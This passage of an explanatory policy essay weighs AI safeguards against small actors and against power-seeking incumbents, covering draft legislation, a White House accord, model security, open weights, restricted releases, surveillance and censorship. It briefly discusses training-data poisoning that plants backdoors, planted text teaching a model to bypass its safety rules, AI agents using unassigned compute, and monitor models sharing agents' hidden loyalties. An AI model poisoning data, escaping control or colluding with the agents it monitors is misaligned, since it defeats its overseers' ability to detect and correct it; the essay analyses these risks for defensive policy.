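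The government would enforce these tests, which would constrain developers. The tests would help against small actors by keeping dangerous models away from them, and against misaligned AI by looking for systems that might escape control. They would do little about a president or chief executive with an obedient model, because seizing power isn't one of the four risks.

There is a good argument for leaving seizures of power off the list of risks that let officials block a model. If they were on it, officials could use the law against AI that helped the opposition organize. Amodei says the power to block must apply only to the four listed risks, with protections against political favoritism. A narrow list therefore restrains the government as well as the companies, but it leaves coups to other laws.

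He proposes several of those separately:

- Autonomous weapons should answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly following orders. Judges or a legal review panel might hold an off switch, or developers could train the weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight.
- Governments should not be able to use fully autonomous weapons at home, even for policing.
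- Government agencies should no longer be able to buy Americans' data from private companies and analyze it in bulk.
- Anyone facing action by the government, such as a prosecution, should have AI at least as capable as the AI used against them.

Legislatures and courts would enforce these measures against governments. The ban on domestic use is the easiest to enforce, because a court needn't decide whether a particular order is legitimate, and anyone can see armed robots in the street. The off switch is a better protection against a sudden coup if it works despite attempts to disable it, but a president might appoint the people who hold it. Equal access to AI would help a defendant prepare a case, but that wouldn't protect the defendant if the government ignored the verdict.

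For companies, Amodei recommends more separation of power than is usual in private business. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic itself designed the trust, and Amodei thinks the industry should look for mechanisms that go further.

Anthropic has since turned its testing proposals into a draft law. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress. The bill would require large developers to test their models, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Department of Commerce.

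The draft would allow the government to block a model only if there is a foreseeable, near-term risk that it will cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

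Requiring a judge's approval would make it harder for a president to shut down a company he disliked, but it would not stop him from sparing a company he liked, since his own Commerce Department could decide not to bring a case. A coup that used obedient robots to occupy the legislature would probably fall outside the draft law, even if more than 50 people died, because nobody would have used a biological weapon or hacked anything and the AI would not have escaped. The whistleblower protections might be the draft's most useful defense against such a plot.

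### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on AI safety. As reported in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company promises four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls that monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking into systems.
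2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and outside auditors and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it has no legal force, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. It also lacks detailed standards for what auditors must test. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, still considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation.

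The accord constrains AI companies, which enforce it on themselves. Although the president signed it, none of the four layers applies to the government's use of AI. The accord should help most against small actors and misaligned AI, because the controls are designed to find them.

Its effect on a company's own leaders is less certain. The internal team presumably works for the chief executive, and the company hires the auditor. Only the board committee has authority over the chief executive, so most of the protection depends on whether its members can overrule that person without losing their seats. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him. An auditor might also find a secret loyalty while checking whether a model behaves as intended, but only if asked to look for one.

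A company that broke its promise might still face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies that deceive the public. A false claim about safety audits could qualify. But the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate federal AI policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), another of the force's leaders is a senior official from the Pentagon, which was fighting one of the signatories in court. An administration could pursue a company it disliked and ignore the same conduct by one it favored.

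The companies have since agreed to some deadlines. They met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Deadlines make it easier for the public to notice if a company does nothing, but the companies still face no penalty for missing them.

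State laws have more force. Tam's *United States* describes a California law that has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. In October, California also created a process for validating AI auditors, which could make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one. Congress is considering several stricter bills but has not passed any. State enforcement is particularly useful when the federal government protects a favored company, because state officials don't work for the president. It is much less useful against the president himself, because these laws regulate developers and don't cover the military.

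### Security against everyone

Banerjee and Aarne study how to prevent secret or unauthorized changes to AI systems, and their list of possible attackers includes foreign states, company insiders, terrorist organizations and misaligned AI agents. The same protections can work against all of them because they all have to reach a model's training data, its weights or the computers it runs on without being noticed.

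Training data is a weak point because so much of it comes from the public internet. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Anthropic study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text taught the model how users could bypass its safety rules. A state could do this on a larger scale, and a misaligned system that helped prepare its successor's training data could do it from inside the company. Filtering the data and recording where each piece came from would help against all three.

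A company can also keep a tamper-proof log of who trains, changes or runs its models, and have someone monitor it. Suppose the log shows a large, unexplained training run one night. An employee might be stripping the safety training from a copy he means to steal. The chief executive might be building a secret loyalty into a model, or an AI system might be using computers that nobody assigned to it. A security team can stop the run before finding out which of these is happening.

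If the chief executive ordered the run, however, he can tell the team to leave it alone. Access rules have to apply to him too, and the log protects against him only if he can't edit it and somebody outside his control also receives it, such as an independent director, an outside auditor or a regulator.

Once a company runs millions of AI agents, people can't review everything the agents do, so other AI systems will have to do most of the monitoring. If the monitors and the agents come from the same model, the monitors might share the agents' hidden loyalty or misaligned aim. Using an older model or a rival developer's model would reduce this risk, though a rival's model might be worse at understanding the agents' actions, and its own loyalty would be in doubt.

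Banerjee and Aarne consider all the main protections significantly underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will fix this. They want the US government to publish security standards, fund research and share intelligence about threats. They also want its intelligence agencies to test AI companies' security by attacking it. The government knows more than any company about how foreign spies work, so its help would be valuable against other states. But an agency that practiced breaking into AI companies would also learn how to tamper with their models for its own government. Reporting the test results to Congress and the courts, as well as to the president, would make such tampering harder to hide.

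## Where protection against one misuser strengthens the other

An intelligence agency that tests an AI company's security also learns how to break in. Several larger proposals have a similar drawback. Some keep dangerous AI away from strangers by giving somebody else more control over it, while others spread control by giving strangers more access. Martin warns that protecting people from terrorists may require the opposite of what protects them from a surveillance state.

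### Open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a terrorist can remove the safety training and run the model where nobody monitors its use. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer can't recall it. This is the best argument against publishing, since tests before release can't cover everything people will later do to a model.

The best argument for publishing a model's weights is that it limits the power of whoever controls AI. A company can cut off a customer, and a president can order it to, but neither can easily take a model away from thousands of people who already have copies. Neither can add a secret loyalty to those copies later.

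Open models give limited protection against powerful incumbents. Running a large model takes expensive machines, which a government can seize. Open models are also some months behind closed ones, so they do more to prevent a lasting monopoly than to stop a company that makes a sudden advance in secret. They help some incumbents too, because a dictator with data centers but no AI industry could use a published model to watch his people.

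In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo uses biological weapons to show that the right policy on open weights may depend on the attacker. People usually worry that terrorists will build such weapons with an open model, which is a reason not to publish one. But Ngo thinks military programs probably built most of the worst biological weapons. A state with such a program will have AI whether or not anyone publishes a model, so publishing would do little for its attack and might help other people defend themselves.

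Whether publishing an open model saves lives can depend on whether a hostile state is also a threat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the model small actors would cause 20,000 expected deaths a year and a hostile state would cause 50,000. Publishing the model raises deaths from small actors to 30,000 and doesn't help the state, but it also lets defenders reduce deaths from every attack by a share *d*. Publishing then saves lives if (1 − *d*) × 80,000 is less than 70,000, so *d* has to be above 12.5%. Without the hostile state, (1 − *d*) × 30,000 would have to be less than 20,000, so *d* would have to be above 33%. If *d* is 20%, publishing increases deaths when small actors are the only threat but reduces them when the state is a threat as well.

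Ngo's example depends on the state already having the AI, which is true of the United States and China but may not be true of North Korea. It also depends on defenders needing the weights. A vaccine laboratory could use a closed model under contract, unless the developer or its government refused. The argument for open weights is therefore strongest where defenders have reason to fear being cut off.

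Developers could ease the conflict by giving defenders access months before publishing a model, or by removing dangerous biology from its training data. Ball and Hackemann note that a model can't produce information missing from that data unless someone supplies it later. A skilled group could supply it, but a beginner might not know what was missing. Filtering would help much less with hacking, because finding a flaw to fix takes the same skills as finding one to exploit.

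### Project Glasswing and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to limit dangerous hacking abilities to selected users. In April 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Its own staff and a few outside customers could use the model, and Project Glasswing extended access to organizations that run important digital infrastructure, including Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic gave these partners access so they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic argued that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI could improve substantially within months.

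OpenAI instead restricted some of a model's functions. In September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI had placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, selected organizations received the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a program called Daybreak.

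Both approaches hinder small actors. An outsider has to trick the public version or wait for another model, and meanwhile defenders can fix the flaws the outsider might have used. How much this helps depends on how long the wait is. A comparable model, GPT-5.5, was released to the public soon after Mythos Preview, although OpenAI could still monitor its users. Attackers who wanted a model that nobody could monitor would probably have had to wait several months for an open-weight one.

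Restricting access to a model also gives a few organizations abilities everyone else lacks. A company that can search its own software for flaws can also search a competitor's or a government's, and a promise to use the model only for defense is hard to enforce.

Anthropic also had to decide whose infrastructure to protect first. A hospital or small country it left out would depend on an American company's judgment, with no agreed rule to appeal to. In a political crisis, a plotter wouldn't need to steal the best hacking tool if he ran the company that rationed it or could pressure its leaders.

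Developers could publish their criteria for access and let an independent body hear appeals. They could also give early access to courts, legislatures and election authorities, which need secure computers as much as banks do and might one day have to resist a coup. But someone could steal or leak the model from any new recipient, so some of the conflict would remain.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

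Restricting access may stop working if destruction becomes easy enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilization that invents it.

He illustrates this with nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose it had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Scientists could not have kept the method secret for long, and no government could have removed all glass from circulation. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would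 have destroyed many cities.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

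- States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, two of which closely match the small actor and the powerful incumbent.

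| Vulnerability | Who does the damage | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Individuals or small groups, because mass destruction is easy | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type 2a | States or other powerful actors, because destruction pays | Nuclear weapons that reward whoever strikes first |
| Type 2b | A great many people, each doing slight damage | Much worse global warming |
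| Type 0 | Nobody intends harm | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Whether a weapon creates a type 1 vulnerability depends on both how hard it is to make and how much harm it can do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same work produced a pathogen that could kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

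Bostrom doubts that persuading would-be attackers to give up would help much. Halving the share of people who attempt attacks would halve the deaths in the earlier formula for expected deaths, but he estimates that it would reduce the risk of devastation from type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%, because one attacker with a black ball might be enough. Suppose 100,000 people are willing to attack, and the number needed to devastate civilization is between 1 and 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing people would lower the chance of devastation only from 100% to 94%.

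Bostrom's general remedy for type 1 is policing that can intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. In an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year.

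Someone could release the pathogen in a single country that refused to take part. Bostrom therefore thinks protection against some vulnerabilities would also require a world authority that could compel every state to act. That authority could also ban first strikes, which surveillance inside each country would not prevent. He adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, one dominant superpower that could impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

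The objection is that a government able to stop every terrorist could also stop every protest. Bostrom accepts that mass surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even a well-meaning government might jail many innocent people. He expects that, after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people were a plotter, that ratio would put about 800,000 innocent people in prison.

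Waiting until the danger is clear might not work either, because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Bostrom considers building it early and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it could make oppression more likely, though a system designed calmly might be less dangerous than one built in a panic.

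Bostrom argues only that the hypothesis gives one reason for more surveillance and world governance. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or that his remedy would be right overall. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* rejects even this narrower claim, though its author accepts in an online exchange that Bostrom claims no more. One reason to reject the claim is that vaccines, drugs and protective equipment might contain an engineered pandemic without universal surveillance. Another is that a regime with total surveillance would not need to prevent pandemics to stay in power, and might even start one.

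The second reason is particularly important for comparing misusers, because surveillance of citizens does little to stop their own government from using a biological weapon. Bostrom himself points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people, so stronger control at home could make type 2a vulnerabilities worse.

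*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that surveillance could help catch coup plotters as well as bioterrorists. It might well catch a colonel who is planning a coup, but a minister who is planning one and runs the surveillance system could remove his own name from the list of suspects.

Bostrom suggests a safeguard called "structured transparency", in which several independent parties would have to approve any use of the system and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. Some real systems fall far short of this. Sania and colleagues found that centralized surveillance systems leave fewer institutions able to veto abuse, and that Moscow's Sfera is exempt from legal oversight of biometric systems. They also warn that fragmented systems have their own risks.

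Narrower monitoring avoids much of the conflict. Bostrom suggests tracking important materials, checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories, and having a few closely watched suppliers make DNA, so that DNA machines are not sold to just anyone. These measures affect thousands of biologists, whereas the panopticon would affect everybody. They would fail if someone discovered a weapon that anyone could make from household materials, but nobody has yet shown such a weapon is possible.

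### One national project or several

A government worried about theft might merge its country's leading AI projects into one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, examines how this would affect security, racing and the concentration of power.

The best security argument for having one project instead of several is that a thief needs to break into only the weakest of several. If each of five projects had a 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one lost them would be about 23%. A single project would be safer if its risk stayed below 23%, and it would probably have more money and government help with security.

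A centralized project would also attract more serious attacks, possibly sooner. If it grew very large, attackers could try to get in through more employees and buildings. Forethought therefore thinks centralization is more likely to protect model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has great resources and would have an even stronger motive to steal them. The government could also help several companies meet high security standards without merging them.

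A single project would be easier for its own leaders to misuse. They would have no domestic rivals with the expertise to expose a secret loyalty, and no need to sell their best AI to keep up with competitors. The project would also be closer to the government, leaving fewer independent centers of power.

Merging the projects would reduce racing between Western companies, but it might prompt China to centralize and speed up too, so the effect on the race with China is unclear. Forethought's note tentatively concludes that one project would probably be worse, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses that nobody should be confident either way. The note puts the risk of disaster from misalignment at under 10%. Someone closer to MIRI's view, which puts that risk much higher, might accept a greater risk of dictatorship if one project made it easier to slow down. Even *AI Centralization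 and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of centralization, concedes that decentralized development may make it harder to coordinate on safety.

The project could have limited powers from the start. For example, it might do only the most expensive training and the safety tests, then share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Another proposal would require any leading developer to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing used for its best one. That would limit the developer's lead, but every extra copy would give thieves another target.

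Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring such limits. A company with competitors has to sell its products to survive, but a monopoly can abandon a policy of sharing. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a more extreme case, in which rapid progress lets the first project to build AGI determine what happens next in the world, and others regain power only if the project chooses to give it back.

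*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself show that people will lose control permanently. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. For a single project, one explanation is that the same officials might control the best AI, the inspectors' access to it and the forces that would have to shut it down. A project answerable to several institutions with independent access to the AI would be much less dangerous.

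### Alignment methods as a censor's tools

Censors can use other safety methods besides refusal training. Ball and Hackemann describe three stages at which developers control what a model will tell people, and the controls at each stage can be used for safety or for censorship.

| Stage | Use against small actors | Use by a censor | How hard it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | Leave out dangerous biology | Leave out a massacre | Very expensive, but the change is fundamental |
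| Later training | Reward refusals to help with weapons | Reward refusals to criticize the ruler | Cheaper, and further training can undo it |
| Controls while the model runs | Block an answer about a pathogen | Block an answer about a politician | Cheap and quick, but superficial |

*Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping before a refusal replaced it. Presumably a separate filter had caught the answer. A filter for pathogen recipes could work in much the same way, and methods that make one kind of filter more accurate would probably make the other more accurate too.

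Ball and Hackemann consider the view that jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's restrictions, are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the virtual private networks that people in repressive countries use to get past internet censorship. A developer who made jailbreaks impossible would stop some poisoners, but would also give a censor a model that nobody could trick into giving accurate answers the censor had blocked.

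Alignment methods may add to a censor's power even in China, which can already ban foreign models outright. A ban makes it clear to people that the government is hiding something, whereas a model with a slight slant may not. Courts in democracies can protect free speech, but they may be less help against companies, since the US Constitution might partly protect a company that makes its own chatbot biased.

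Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop. They propose letting independent auditors examine how companies align their models, developing better tests for censorship that don't require a company's cooperation, and preserving competition so that people can choose another model. But competition creates the same problem, because people can switch chatbots whether they want an honest answer about Tiananmen Square or help with a poison.

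Developers could reduce this problem by all refusing the same short, public list of the most dangerous kinds of request and competing on everything else, but they would have to keep the list from growing. Ball and Hackemann offer a useful test, which counts a restriction as misuse if it violates internationally recognized human rights or serves a powerful few at the expense of users. Under that test, a ban on criticizing the president would be misuse, but a refusal to help with a pathogen would not.

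### Measures that serve both aims

Giving defenders early access to a model concentrates power least when their defenses keep working after everyone else gets the model. A bank's repair of a security flaw still works then, and so does a vaccine that a laboratory designed with the model. A defense that always needs a better model than the attacker's would require permanent privileged access, which is much more dangerous.

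Pandemic preparedness creates even less conflict, though it would not stop a bloodless coup. Bostrom recommends speeding up technologies that are mainly protective, such as air filtration and outbreak monitoring, relative to dangerous ones. Filtering air protects people whoever the attacker is, and it gives nobody control over an AI model. But a government that attacked its own people could lock up a central stock of masks, so supplies kept in homes and hospitals would protect people better in that case. Monitoring sewage for pathogens gives a ruler less power than tracking everyone's phone.

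Shared control could limit the abuse of surveillance systems, restricted models or a national project, but it would cause some delay. Suppose three independent institutions must all approve a use, and each has a 10% chance of approving an abusive request and a 10% chance of blocking an urgent, legitimate one. Abuse gets through 0.1% of the time, but a legitimate request fails 27% of the time. If any two of the three can approve a use, both figures are 2.8%. Requiring all three is better if the greater danger is someone gaining power that can't be taken back, while requiring two is better if it is failing to stop an attack in time. Neither rule helps much if one president appoints the leaders of all three institutions.

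Shared control can't settle the conflict over open weights, because nobody can require three people to approve each use of a file that anyone can copy. Deciding whether to publish the weights is hardest when a model could help a small group kill millions but could also free people from dependence on a government they have reason to fear. Releasing the model in stages gives defenders more time, but the last stage, publishing the weights, still can't be undone.

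The conflict over a single project will also remain if its leaders can ignore the institutions meant to restrain them. Restricted release is less worrying while competitors catch up quickly, but a company that pulled far ahead could turn a temporary advantage into lasting power. Censorship will remain a risk because developers can't build a refusal method that works only for good causes. The conflict over surveillance is the easiest for governments to avoid for now, because they can monitor dangerous laboratories and materials instead of everyone. They could no longer avoid it if it turned out that people could make a weapon from household materials.
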